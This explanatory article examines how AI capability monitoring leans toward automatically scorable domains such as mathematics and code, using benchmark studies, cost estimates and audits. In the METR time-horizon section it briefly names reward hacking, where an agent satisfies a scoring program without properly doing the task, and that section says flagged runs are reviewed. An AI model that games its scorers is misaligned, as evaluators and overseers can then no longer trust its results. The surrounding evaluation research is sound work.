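# Streetlight Bias Toward Automatically Scorable Domains in AI Capability Monitoring

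## What is streetlight bias, and how are AI capabilities monitored?

Streetlight bias is the tendency to search where it is easy to look instead of where the target is likely to be. It affects capability monitoring, the repeated measurement of what artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do to notice important changes early. Monitors rely mostly on mathematics and programming tests because software can score the answers. They rarely measure persuasion, scientific judgment, long-term strategy or physical skill because these require human judges, long trials or laboratories.

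The name comes from a joke. A policeman finds a drunk man looking for his keys under a streetlight and asks whether he lost them there. The man says he lost them in the park, but the light is here.

Older versions of the story have no drunk and no keys. In an undated Persian version, the folk character Nasreddin loses a ring in a dark room and looks for it in the yard, where he can see better. The earliest printed version known to O'Toole (*Joke: I'm looking here because the light is better*, 2013) appeared in the Boston Herald on 24 May 1924. In it, a man loses a $2 bill on Atlantic Avenue and looks for it in Copley Square. The philosopher Abraham Kaplan brought the story into the study of scientific method. In *The Conduct of Inquiry* (1964), he complained that "the principle of the drunkard's search" spoiled much work in behavioral science and much of the philosophy written about it. He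 thought philosophers refined neat reconstructions of scientific reasoning and neglected the reasoning that scientists use.

As the short blog post *Looking under the lamppost* (The Universe of Disco, 2023) points out, searching under the lamp first makes sense for someone who has no idea where they dropped their wallet, as long as they are ready to search the alley later. It wastes time if they already know the wallet is in the alley.

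### Benchmarks and indicator sets

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses GSM8K as its example. GSM8K is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. Its tasks are grade-school math word problems, and its metric is exact match, which counts an answer as correct only if it equals the stored one. Exact match is one kind of automatic scoring, in which a program does the marking. Other kinds include running tests on code and checking formal proofs.

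An indicator is a quantity that someone tracks over time as a sign of a capability or a risk, and an indicator set is the collection of indicators that a monitor watches. HELM Capabilities, a suite of benchmarks from Stanford University, can serve as an indicator set. In *Benchmarks distract us from what matters*, Reiter welcomed the suite's stated aim of covering diverse abilities but found its contents disappointing. It included two sets of difficult questions, MMLU-Pro and GPQA, which Reiter thinks measure similar things, and no applied benchmark. Adding indicators to a set can therefore do little to broaden the range of abilities it covers.

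Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. Bean and colleagues illustrate it with AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. The exam uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score would not predict how well the model handles large numbers. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains a partial statistical check. Scores on several tests of one ability should rise and fall together, and the pattern of correlations should also separate that ability from others. Mathematics has enough benchmarks for this comparison, but abilities with one benchmark or none can't be checked this way.

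### Two faults that resemble streetlight bias

Streetlight bias is a bias in choosing what to measure. Reiter, who works on AI support for patients, reports that language models often write things that patients find upsetting. Emotional sensitivity therefore matters a great deal in this work, but Reiter tried and failed to get backing for benchmarks of it. Such neglect reinforces itself, because an ability without a benchmark looks unimportant, and few people build benchmarks for abilities that look unimportant. It may also slow development. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that AI systems may still be unable to keep learning over long periods partly because no strong benchmark exists for that ability.

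Poor construct validity is a flaw in the measure, and it can occur even when the ability being tested is well chosen. The same work cites image classifiers that recognize cows more readily on grass than on a beach. A test made entirely of pasture photographs would overstate how well such a classifier recognizes cows. Recognizing cows is still a reasonable ability to test, and adding photographs of cows on beaches would fix the test.

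Goodhart's law concerns a later problem, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt describes the worry that as developers compete on a public test, their models will come to exploit accidents in its data and scores will rise faster than ability. His evidence from image recognition is milder than the law would suggest. Developers competed fiercely for nearly a decade on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled pictures. Researchers later trained the main model designs of that period on ImageNot, a noisy dataset that they had made as unlike ImageNet as possible except in size, and the designs ranked in the same order. Accuracy figures, however, do not transfer in this way from one dataset to another. Hardt is less confident about language models, because they learn from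 huge crawls of the internet and evaluators cannot know how much test-like material a given model has seen.

Better test items help with poor validity, and secret or frequently replaced items help against Goodhart's law. Neither remedy reduces streetlight bias, because a valid and secret mathematics test still leaves persuasion unmeasured. However, streetlight bias becomes a validity problem for the whole set of tests when someone reads mathematics and coding scores as a measure of general AI capability.

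### Who monitors, and what rests on the results

Developers test their own models during training and before release. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and independent evaluators such as the non-profit METR also run tests. Forecasters mostly project the published numbers forward.

*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) describes four uses of evaluation. Engineers look for errors and choose between designs; buyers pick a model for their purpose; operators and regulators judge whether a system is ready and how likely serious errors are; and researchers study what a model can do in general. Scores also have uses beyond these four. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) calls the benchmark score a governance instrument because companies put it in press releases, it appears in regulatory filings, and the public uses it to rank systems.

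The most important safety decisions concern capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer's safety policy or a regulator requires stronger safeguards. A threshold offers no protection if nobody measures the relevant ability, because a model can then cross it unnoticed.

### From task to published number

METR's time horizon is one of the most widely discussed indicators of AI capability, and the method for calculating it from tasks is unusually well documented. The 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human takes, that an AI agent is predicted to have a 50% chance of completing. An agent is an AI model with tools and permission to take many steps toward a goal. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the software that supplies the tools and manages the loop of actions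 and results.

METR starts with more than a hundred self-contained tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with a success criterion that a program can check. It pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can, and measures each task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person succeeds in one hour and another in four, the task counts as a two-hour task. When METR lacks reliable times, it uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks.

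Staff then choose a scaffold and adjust it on a small, separate set of tasks before the agent attempts each task in the main set six times. Language models and keyword searches flag runs that may contain reward hacking, in which an agent satisfies the scoring program without doing the job properly. Several people then review the flagged runs. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks.

The last step is a curve. For a task that takes a human time t, the fitted probability of success has the form

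p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b ln t)),

where a and b are the constants that best match the agent's successes and failures. The probability is one half when a = b ln t, so the 50% horizon is e^(a/b). METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which is shorter by a factor of e^(1.39/b); the steeper the curve, the closer together the two lie. For an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5, the 50% horizon came to about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length the agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The number describes how hard the tasks are for people. It does not describe how long the agent works, which is usually much less.

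The trend in AI time horizons is more robust than any single estimate. The formula for a horizon assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time the task takes humans. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and recomputed the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AIs. Difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so a rise in the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is a much smaller improvement than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. Estimates also depend on choices in the analysis. METR (2026) reported that correcting one modeling mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that counting failed human attempts would raise horizons by 28 to 47%, but that the doubling time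 changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

None of these checks addresses how the tasks are chosen. METR (2026) says its suite was meant to capture skills for research or software engineering, and that it has few tasks left that the newest models fail. On its method page, METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update in November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of these tasks, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

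Forecasters extend the curve well beyond the tasks it is based on. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared one such extension with company data on real research work. At 80% success, the extension gave task lengths 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

### How automatic marking became the norm

For its first three decades, AI research had no shared way to settle which approach worked better. In *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), senior language researchers recall that colleagues judged toy demonstrations by how astonishing they were. The main American funder was DARPA, the US military's research agency. Its program managers lacked the expertise to assess the work and watched speakers and their rivals for signs of nervousness, according to Koch and Peterson's *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024).

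Funding collapsed in the 1980s after the field failed to deliver on large promises. In 1985, DARPA manager Allen Sears proposed a contest that would show a return on the money. Teams would build programs to transcribe speech, and the program that got the most words right on unseen recordings would win the grant. Every team would have to share its methods. Charles Wayne, also at DARPA, organized the first round in 1987. A statistical model from BBN Technologies narrowly beat a rule-based system from Carnegie Mellon University. The next year, with five more teams invited, it won decisively against the rule-based system. Theorists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering," but counting correct words, though a crude measure, settled the dispute after years of argument.

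DARPA named the arrangement the Common Task Framework, and it spread from speech to text search and computer vision. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) lists its standard parts: a prediction problem, a dataset split for training and evaluation, a metric, and a public leaderboard. MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, became the classic example. Koch and Peterson write that a leading score eventually became necessary, though not sufficient, for publication at the major machine-learning venues.

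The statistician David Donoho, cited in Renaissance Philanthropy's *Common task method*, credits the norm with machine translation and with fingerprint and voice recognition on phones. In 2012 an eight-layer neural network beat its rivals on the ImageNet benchmark and set off the deep-learning boom, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). Automatic scoring is now standard. Of the 445 language-model benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 81.3% used exact matching at least in part and 13.0% used human ratings.

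In *Position: There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See*, Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) ask what a field loses when one selection rule dominates, though they do not think benchmarking was a mistake. Some ideas prove useful only later, for purposes nobody foresaw, and must first survive a period of low scores. For example, the LSTM, a neural network for sequences, appeared in 1997, just as researchers were moving to support vector machines, a rival method that looked stronger on the benchmarks used then. The LSTM drew little attention for a decade and later powered voice assistants. The argument's weakness, which Lotfi and colleagues concede, is that nobody can observe the ideas that died, so the size of the loss is unknown.

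Their other argument, which bears more directly on monitoring, is that people came to trust benchmarks on problems whose right answer exists before the test begins, such as whether a photograph contains a bird. Questions about safety and interpretability have no such answer until people agree on a standard. The domains that are expensive to score include both kinds of problem. Whether a message changed someone's mind is a fact, though an expensive one to establish, while experts may continue to disagree about the quality of a research plan.

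DARPA adopted automatic scoring to get measurable returns from speech recognition, long before anyone used benchmarks to watch for dangerous abilities. Starting with abilities that can be scored automatically is a sound strategy for monitoring if the indicators lean only slightly toward mathematics and code, or if danger is likely to appear there first. But if the indicators lean heavily that way and the main risks lie elsewhere, this practice misleads monitors, and adding more tests of the same kind will not reveal those risks.

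## Why are mathematics and code cheap to score and other abilities costly?

A test takes little effort to score when someone can do the judging in advance. Whoever writes a competition problem works out the answer once, and a program can then mark a million attempts against it. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Wei describes tasks that are naturally easier to check than to do, such as a Sudoku. Answer keys and test cases give other tasks the same advantage. Wei's conditions for easy checking include agreement on what a good solution is, a check that takes seconds, the ability to check many solutions at once, and a close match between the check and real quality. By Wei's account, virtually all popular benchmarks of the past ten years meet all four.

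Some tasks are harder to check than to do. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years. Even in mathematics, some answers take about as much work to check as to produce, such as the sum of two 900-digit numbers.

### Four automatic checks

Exact matching, code tests and proof checking need no person to judge each attempt. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) also lists game results as a signal of this kind.

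An exact match shows only that the model's answer agrees with the stored one. The model may have reached the right answer by faulty reasoning or by guessing, which works one time in four on a question with four options. The stored answer may also be wrong. Researchers who rechecked MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, found errors in 6.49% of its items, according to *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026).

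Two correct programs can look entirely different, so evaluators run the code on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. Passing these unit tests shows that the program works on those inputs, but not that it works on others or that it is secure and easy to maintain. Keles, who writes about software verification, points out that the choice of tests is subjective and doubts that two people would write the same ones for the same system. Loose tests let bad code through, and one study cited by Wang and colleagues found insufficient tests in 5.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source projects. Strict tests can fail good code, for example because its output lacks a final line break.

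A formal proof gets the most rigorous check. Someone writes the theorem and its proof in a language such as Lean, and a program confirms that every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps by a permitted rule. This proves the theorem as written, but the formal statement may not mean what the mathematician intended. If someone writes a hypothesis that no number can satisfy by mistake, any conclusion follows from it, and Lean will accept a proof of a worthless theorem. People still have to read the statement, which is usually far shorter than the proof, and decide whether the result matters.

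In a game, the rules determine the winner, so nobody can dispute the result. But a win also depends on the opponent and sometimes on luck, so evaluators need many games to estimate a win rate, and that rate applies only to those opponents under those rules. Some agent tests similarly check the final state of a simulated workplace, for instance whether a booking is in the database. Such checks can be easy to pass. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in the original version of τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents.

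### What makes a domain costly

These checks fail when nobody can write down the right answer beforehand. Yang and colleagues give creative writing and complex agent work as examples, because several outcomes may be valid and their quality depends on context, preferences or long-term consequences. Evaluators then need human judges, usually more than one per output because judges disagree. Judging costs more as the work gets longer. On tasks near the limits of expert ability, judges may need AI help to find errors.

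Some abilities, such as persuasion, are defined by their effects on other people. No program can determine how persuasive a message is from its text alone, so evaluators have to run an experiment. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) asked British adults to rate their agreement with political statements on a scale from 0 to 100. Participants then talked for an average of nine minutes with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated the statements again. The researchers randomly assigned people to different models or to a control group that had no persuasive conversation. They needed the control group to separate the effect of the conversation from other causes, such as answering the same questions twice. Testing 19 models this way required 76,977 participants.

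Outcomes can also arrive too late to be useful for monitoring. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran the experiments for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* from October 2025 to May 2026, and questioned participants again in September to see whether the effects had lasted. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April, before the team had finished testing Opus 4.6. Business strategy takes even longer to assess. *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, by Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, describes how the company Andon Labs gave an AI agent a three-year lease on a San Francisco shop and told it to make a profit. Results collected at the end of the lease would describe a system that was already three years old.

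Dependence on context also makes scoring more expensive. METR writes its tasks so that a newcomer can do them from the instructions alone, whereas most real work draws on earlier conversations, unwritten knowledge or a familiar code base. An evaluator can write this context down, which changes the task, or put the agent into a real organization, where no two runs are alike.

Testing physical skills requires physical equipment. Evaluators can run a thousand copies of a software test at once, but a robot arm or a laboratory experiment runs in real time, uses up materials and needs someone to reset it. A simulator is faster, but its results depend on how well it reproduces the physics.

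The table places four abilities on these dimensions.

| Ability | Is there an agreed right answer? | Does the effect exist only in other people? | When does the outcome arrive? | How much context does it need? | Does it need apparatus? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Yes: attitudes moved or they did not | Yes | In minutes; months for lasting effects | Some: the audience and the issue | No |
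| Scientific judgment | Often not: experts disagree about research plans | No | In months or years | A great deal | Sometimes |
| Long-term strategy | Rarely: luck and skill are hard to separate | Partly: rivals and partners respond | In months or years | A great deal | Rarely |
| Physical skill | Usually: the object is in place or it is not | No | In minutes or hours | Some: the room and the objects | Yes |

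An evaluator with enough money could measure persuasion and physical skill regularly. Money helps less with scientific judgment and long-term strategy, because the evaluator still has to wait for the outcome.

How easy an ability is to score depends on the task rather than the school subject. It is easy to check whether code passes its tests, but judging whether it is well designed takes an experienced reader. Strategy in a board game is easy to score because the game has fixed rules and ends within hours.

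### Building, running, judging and repeating

An indicator has four costs: building the tasks, running the model on them, judging the output, and repeating much of this for every new model.

Building an evaluation is expensive in both kinds of domain. RE-Bench, METR's set of seven research engineering problems, scores agents automatically, but comparing them with people took 71 attempts by experts at up to eight hours each. For their persuasion research in 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues paid professional canvassers £140 an hour to compete with the models and champion debaters £30 an hour, including for about eight hours of preparation each.

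Long coding tasks are still cheap to score automatically, but running them has become expensive. Hugging Face lists costs between $4 and $1,600 for one agent's attempt at 50 SWE-bench tasks, depending on the model and the software around it. Kapoor and colleagues report that an agent spent about $1,000 building and publishing a simple iPhone app, mostly on checking the app's status, and that agents spent about $20,000 writing a C compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), testers of security skills say that good benchmarks are becoming too expensive to build because larger tests use so much computing power.

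The domains differ most in the cost of judging results. Checking a number against the correct answer costs almost nothing. PaperBench, in which agents try to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers, has 8,316 separate grading criteria. A full run costs about $8,000, and grading it with a small AI model costs another $1,320. Hugging Face estimates that a stronger grading model would cost about $830 per paper, or $16,600 for the set, which is about twice the cost of the run itself. In a persuasion trial, the participants provide the measurement, and paying them is a large part of the cost.

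Some of these costs recur with every new model. METR needs about 1,000 runs to estimate each model's time horizon. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, an academic project, spent about $40,000 to run nine models through nine benchmarks once. Repeating this eight times, enough to show how consistent the agents are, would cost about $320,000. Evaluators can often shrink question-and-answer tests 100- to 200-fold and still rank the models in nearly the same order, but they can shrink agent tests only 2- to 3.5-fold.

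Short deadlines also make automatically scored tests more practical. Some testers told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks with a model before its release. That is enough time to run a question set, but not a persuasion trial with a follow-up after a month.

### Mathematics and persuasion priced side by side

Suppose a monitor wants to compare a new model with its predecessor in mathematics and in persuasion. In a mathematics test of 500 questions, each answer is right or wrong. If p is the share of right answers, the standard error of the score, which measures the uncertainty from having only 500 questions, is

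√(p(1 − p)/500).

This is largest when p is one half, at about 2.2 percentage points.

Developers charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word. If each answer takes 10,000 tokens, a test with 500 questions uses 5 million. Hugging Face lists Claude Opus 4.1's output at $75 per million tokens, so one run costs $375. It lists Gemini 2.0 Flash's at 40 cents per million, so a run costs $2.

For persuasion, the monitor assigns people at random to talk with one model or the other and compares the average change in attitude. The number of people needed in each group is

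n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² σ² / δ²,

where σ is the standard deviation of individual results and δ is the difference to be detected. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, which statisticians call 80% power. With σ at 25 points and δ at 2 points, n is about 2,450, so the trial needs 4,900 people.

Both inputs are realistic. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a British persuasion study, planned with a standard deviation of 24.5 points from a pilot. In the 2025 trials by Hackenburg and colleagues, GPT-4.5 and one version of GPT-4o differed by only about 1.25 points, so a monitor would sometimes need to detect differences smaller than 2 points.

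The cost of scoring an ability depends mainly on how much of people's time it takes. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), an American study in which participants chatted for up to ten minutes, the median session lasted 28.8 minutes and participants earned $11.96 an hour. That is about $5.74 per person, or $28,000 for 4,900 people, before staff time and the recruitment platform's fee.

Researchers can lower this cost by adjusting for people's starting attitudes, which explain much of the variation in final attitudes. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* assumed that they explain 45% of it. On that assumption, about 1,350 people per group would be enough, at a total cost of roughly $15,500. The saving is smaller if the 25-point standard deviation already describes changes in attitude rather than final attitudes. Looking for a larger effect also reduces the number of people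 needed. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) aimed for only 500 people per group, with a target effect of 0.15 standard deviations, which would be 3.75 points here.

The comparison so far understates the cost of scoring mathematics, because 500 questions can't reliably reveal a 2-point difference between models either. If each model answered its own random selection of questions, each would need about 9,800. In practice both models answer the same questions, and only those that one model gets right and the other gets wrong help show which is better. If that happens on a tenth of the questions, about 2,000 are enough. The table uses 2,000 questions for mathematics and leaves the adjustment for starting attitudes out of its persuasion costs.

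| | Mathematics test | Persuasion trial |
|---|---|---|
| Needed to detect a 2-point difference | about 2,000 shared questions | about 2,450 people per model |
| Cost of comparing two models | $16 to $3,000 | about $28,000 |
| Cost of adding one more model | $8 to $1,500 | $14,000 to $28,000 |

With an expensive model, the persuasion trial costs about nine times as much as an equally sensitive mathematics test, though a government institute or a large developer could easily afford either. The dollar gap grows with repeated testing. The old model's mathematics answers can be reused, so only the new model has to be run. A persuasion trial needs new participants each time, and because opinions shift with the news, a careful monitor would also retest the old model. Testing ten new models a year would then cost about $280,000 for persuasion, against at most $15,000 for mathematics. The supply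 of participants also limits persuasion trials. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited as many people for their 2026 experiments as the platform's pool, their schedule and their budget allowed, rather than calculating a required sample size.

### Hard-to-score domains also have more faulty tests

Mathematics and code tests are cheap to score, and the largest audit so far also found the fewest faults in them. This matters because a cheap test is of little use if it is badly made. For the audit, Wang and colleagues built an AI agent that checks each task's instructions, software environment and grading method for problems. A fault counts as major if even an expert could not work out from the instructions what would pass, or if the grading does not fit the task. The agent found major faults in 25.7% of the 34,285 tasks it examined, which came from 168 benchmarks.

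The rate was 13.2% in mathematics and 14.1% in coding, compared with 38.4% in professional work such as finance, 41.5% in medicine and 42.2% in safety. In mathematics, 65% of the major problems were unclear instructions. In safety, 51% were in the evaluation, which often depends on AI graders and lists of criteria.

The auditing agent also makes mistakes. When people checked 56 of its major findings, 73% were strictly correct and 91% were at least partly correct. These findings came from 12 prominent benchmarks, the kind developers cite when they release a model, so they are weaker evidence of the agent's accuracy in medicine and safety. Still, false alarms would have to be far more common in those domains to explain a threefold difference.

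A hard subject does not necessarily make a test faulty, either. The agent found major faults in 195 of the 200 tasks it examined from the medical benchmark ClinBench, but in only 17 of 500 from EndoBench, which is also medical. Mathematics benchmarks can be faulty too, and one called Natural Reasoning had major faults in 118 of 200 tasks. Coding benchmarks had lower fault rates, but their faults still affect scores. Wang and colleagues found that removing the faulty tasks from SWE-bench Verified raised average scores by 9.9%.

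The audit covered only tasks with a fixed grading standard. It excluded benchmarks that rely on subjective judgment or test robots, so it has no fault rate for persuasion trials or physical skill. Its figures for medicine and safety show how often tasks are flawed when people fit hard-to-score subjects into a format that a program can mark. Writing more answer keys for such subjects would make them easier to monitor, but at the current fault rate about two in five of the new tasks would be seriously flawed.

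## How far do current indicators lean toward mathematics and code?

Computing and mathematics account for far more of the tasks in agent benchmarks than any other kind of work, though few people work in those fields. The tests that AI developers advertise most also lean toward these fields. Less popular benchmarks lean less heavily toward them, and newer tests of office work have begun to reduce the imbalance.

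### Agent benchmarks compared with American jobs

In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026), Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues compared 43 agent benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, with Americans' paid work. (This is a different team from the Wang group that audited faulty tasks.) They used O\*NET, a US government database that lists what people do in 1,016 occupations across 23 job families. Its categories are based on human jobs, so they do not depend on what is easy to test.

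Some benchmarks contain thousands of nearly identical tasks, and classifying them all would have been expensive. The team therefore drew tasks in batches of five and stopped when new batches added almost no new kinds of work, which left 10,288 tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5 then used each task's instructions to match it to one or more job families and one or more of 41 work activities, which the team calls skills. People who checked a sample by hand agreed with the model about nine times in ten. The paper describes the sample inconsistently, once as 90 tasks in total and once as 20 from each benchmark.

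Computer and mathematical work, mostly programming, dominated the benchmarks, although the team puts that work at 7.6% of US employment. Other kinds of desk work hardly appeared. The team estimates that management is 88% digital, so an agent could in principle attempt much of it, but it accounts for 1.4% of the benchmark examples. Architecture and engineering is 71% digital and accounts for 0.7% of the examples, while legal work is 70% digital and accounts for 0.3%.

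These are shares of 19,179 examples, more than the number of sampled tasks, probably because a task that matches two job families counts twice. About 58 of these examples, across all 43 benchmarks, are legal. Weighting jobs by pay instead of headcount does not remove the mismatch, because management is among the highest fields in total wages.

The size of the computing share depends partly on how the model classified tasks. The team classes only 8 of the 43 benchmarks, with a quarter of the sampled tasks, as software engineering. Much of the computing share therefore probably comes from other benchmarks, such as science benchmarks in which the agent writes code to analyze data. The instructions can also be ambiguous. A request to build a music recommendation system could be classified as media because of its subject or as computing because of the work it requires.

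Benchmarks also cover skills unevenly. Their tasks mostly involve getting information and working with computers, which make up 3.1% and 2.4% of employment when weighted by how important each skill is in each occupation. Interacting with other people is part of most jobs, but benchmarks cover it very little. The two benchmarks of social behavior supplied 340 of the 10,288 sampled tasks.

The benchmarks touched 35 of the 41 skills (85.4%) but only 13 of the 23 job families (56.5%), and a single simple task was enough to count as touching a field. Outside computing, business and office work, Wang and colleagues found few tasks that took more than about six steps, so the benchmarks include little complex work in most fields.

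The study left out ordinary question sets, which cover some of the neglected fields better than agent benchmarks do. It also included only two benchmarks of physical work. Many robotics tests specify the goal with a picture or use very simple instructions, and the team could not meaningfully match these to occupations. Its results for physical jobs are therefore less reliable than its results for desk jobs.

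Wang and colleagues attribute the pattern to "methodological convenience," meaning that benchmark builders favor fields where instructions are easy to write and results are easy to check. This fits the fact that mathematics is easier to score than persuasion, but the study counted tasks and did not test why people built them. The same pattern could also arise because benchmark builders are often programmers who know software best, or because AI companies have good commercial reasons to care about coding.

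### A map of the gaps

The company Mercor applied a similar method in *A benchmark map of the US economy*. It matched 29 benchmarks to 923 O\*NET occupations and counted a work task as covered if a model had matched at least five benchmark items to it. An occupation counted as covered if it had even one such task.

Even by this lenient rule, only 208 of the 923 occupations (23%) are covered. The map covers 924 of 18,797 work tasks (about 5%). A covered occupation therefore has four or five covered tasks on average, while a typical occupation has about 20 tasks.

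Coverage reached 29 of 36 occupations in computing and mathematics and 33 of 48 in business and finance, but only 12 of 89 among healthcare practitioners and 9 of 62 in education. Ten job families of mostly manual and service work, such as construction, food preparation and transport, together had 15 covered occupations out of 382, and six of those families had none.

The map understates how much more benchmarks cover computing than other fields, since Mercor limited the number of benchmarks per job family. It did so largely because popular benchmarks contain so many software engineering and research tasks. The map also understates overall coverage, because any list of 29 benchmarks misses some that exist. Mercor calls the results provisional for this reason.

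Mercor also makes money by filling such gaps. *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, by its chief executive, Foody (2026), announces that the company has raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, and describes its business of supplying AI developers and other companies with training data and evaluations. The map also includes Mercor's own benchmarks. Its selection rules are public, and its counts of occupations are fairly simple. Its estimate that 90% of American working hours go to tasks with little or no coverage is more doubtful, because it depends on a language model's guesses about how workers divide their time.

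The map offers some evidence about why the gaps exist. Work tasks were more likely to be covered if they belonged to occupations with a large total wage bill. Benchmarks covered many of the lawyers' tasks that AI might affect, but little of the work of legal secretaries and court clerks, which is about as exposed to AI. Ease of scoring does not explain this well, since a clerk's paperwork is probably no harder to check than a lawyer's memo. Outside software, benchmark builders seem to favor occupations with high total wages. However, part of the pattern arises because Mercor selected benchmarks for their economic value.

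### What developers highlight

Most people see only the scores that developers put in their announcements. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) recorded every benchmark in the announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025, and found 231 different ones.

The study's figure of 41.7% for mathematics is a share of subject labels, not of benchmarks. The study gave the 15 most popular benchmarks 24 labels in all, ten of them for mathematics. An exam with some mathematics questions received that label alongside its others. Sorting the 15 benchmarks by their main content gives a clearer picture.

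| Main content | Benchmarks | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | AIME 2025, AIME 2024, MATH, HMMT 2025 | 4 |
| Code | LiveCodeBench, SWE-bench Verified, Aider Polyglot | 3 |
| Academic exam questions | GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro, MMMU, Humanity's Last Exam, MMLU, MMMLU | 6 |
| Factual recall | SimpleQA | 1 |
| Following instructions | IF-Eval | 1 |

Seven of the 15 indicators test only mathematics or code. Adding GPQA Diamond, a set of questions in physics, chemistry and biology, makes eight, and adding the other exams makes 13. All 15 can be marked against stored answers, code tests or fixed rules.

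The exams cover more subjects than the table suggests. In the five that Baack and colleagues examined closely, about 10% of the questions were mathematics and 19% were humanities and social sciences. The balance varies greatly between exams. In Humanity's Last Exam, which its makers describe as a test at the frontier of human knowledge, 41% of the questions are mathematics.

Less popular benchmarks lean less toward mathematics and code. Based on the study's percentages, about 51 of the 231 benchmarks have a mathematics label and about 25 have a coding label, so at most a third have either. About 46 test understanding of images, sound or video. Two test orientation in three-dimensional space, which is the closest any of them come to testing physical skill. None of the study's 22 categories is for persuasion.

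This variety is of limited use for tracking progress over time. Each of 146 benchmarks was used by only one developer, and 89 appeared in only one release. Anyone comparing models from different companies has to rely on the popular tests, which lean most heavily toward mathematics and code.

Developers also describe the same test in different ways. LiveCodeBench was designed to measure coding, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it as a coding test. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes listed it under reasoning. Readers of those announcements could easily take a coding score as evidence of a much broader ability.

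As 2025 went on, announcements highlighted mathematics and coding less often and tests of agents more often. Twelve of the new benchmarks fell into a category called strategic planning, which here means working out the intermediate steps toward a goal rather than running a business or a campaign for a year.

The change continued in 2026. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the announcements for GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 gave no scores for MMLU or for MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. One possible reason is that the strongest models had come close to the maximum score on both, though developers may also drop a test because it is expensive or their model does badly on it. In recent announcements, developers favor GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam and the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI, which are harder but which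 a program can still mark against a known answer.

Announcements are also advertising, so they probably leave out many of a developer's internal tests. None of the 231 benchmarks in them dealt with safety, which developers usually cover in separate technical documents. The study is therefore better evidence of what the public sees than of what developers measure.

### How a composite index inherits the lean

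People who want a single number often quote a composite. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks to place models from different years on one scale. Indices of this kind usually borrow a formula from educational testing. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

s = 1 / (1 + e^−k(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and k describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The analyst estimates all three from a table of models and their scores. A model can miss some of the benchmarks and still receive a value for C, which is why the method can link old models with new ones.

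The formula represents everything a model can do with one number, C, and has no term for a test's subject. If most of the components are mathematics and code tests, C mostly reflects what those tests have in common. Suppose an analyst adds a persuasion test on which the models that are best at mathematics do no better than the others. The fit will give that test a k near zero, so it will barely affect the index. Adding a few tests from domains that are hard to score automatically can therefore change a composite less than their share of the components would suggest.

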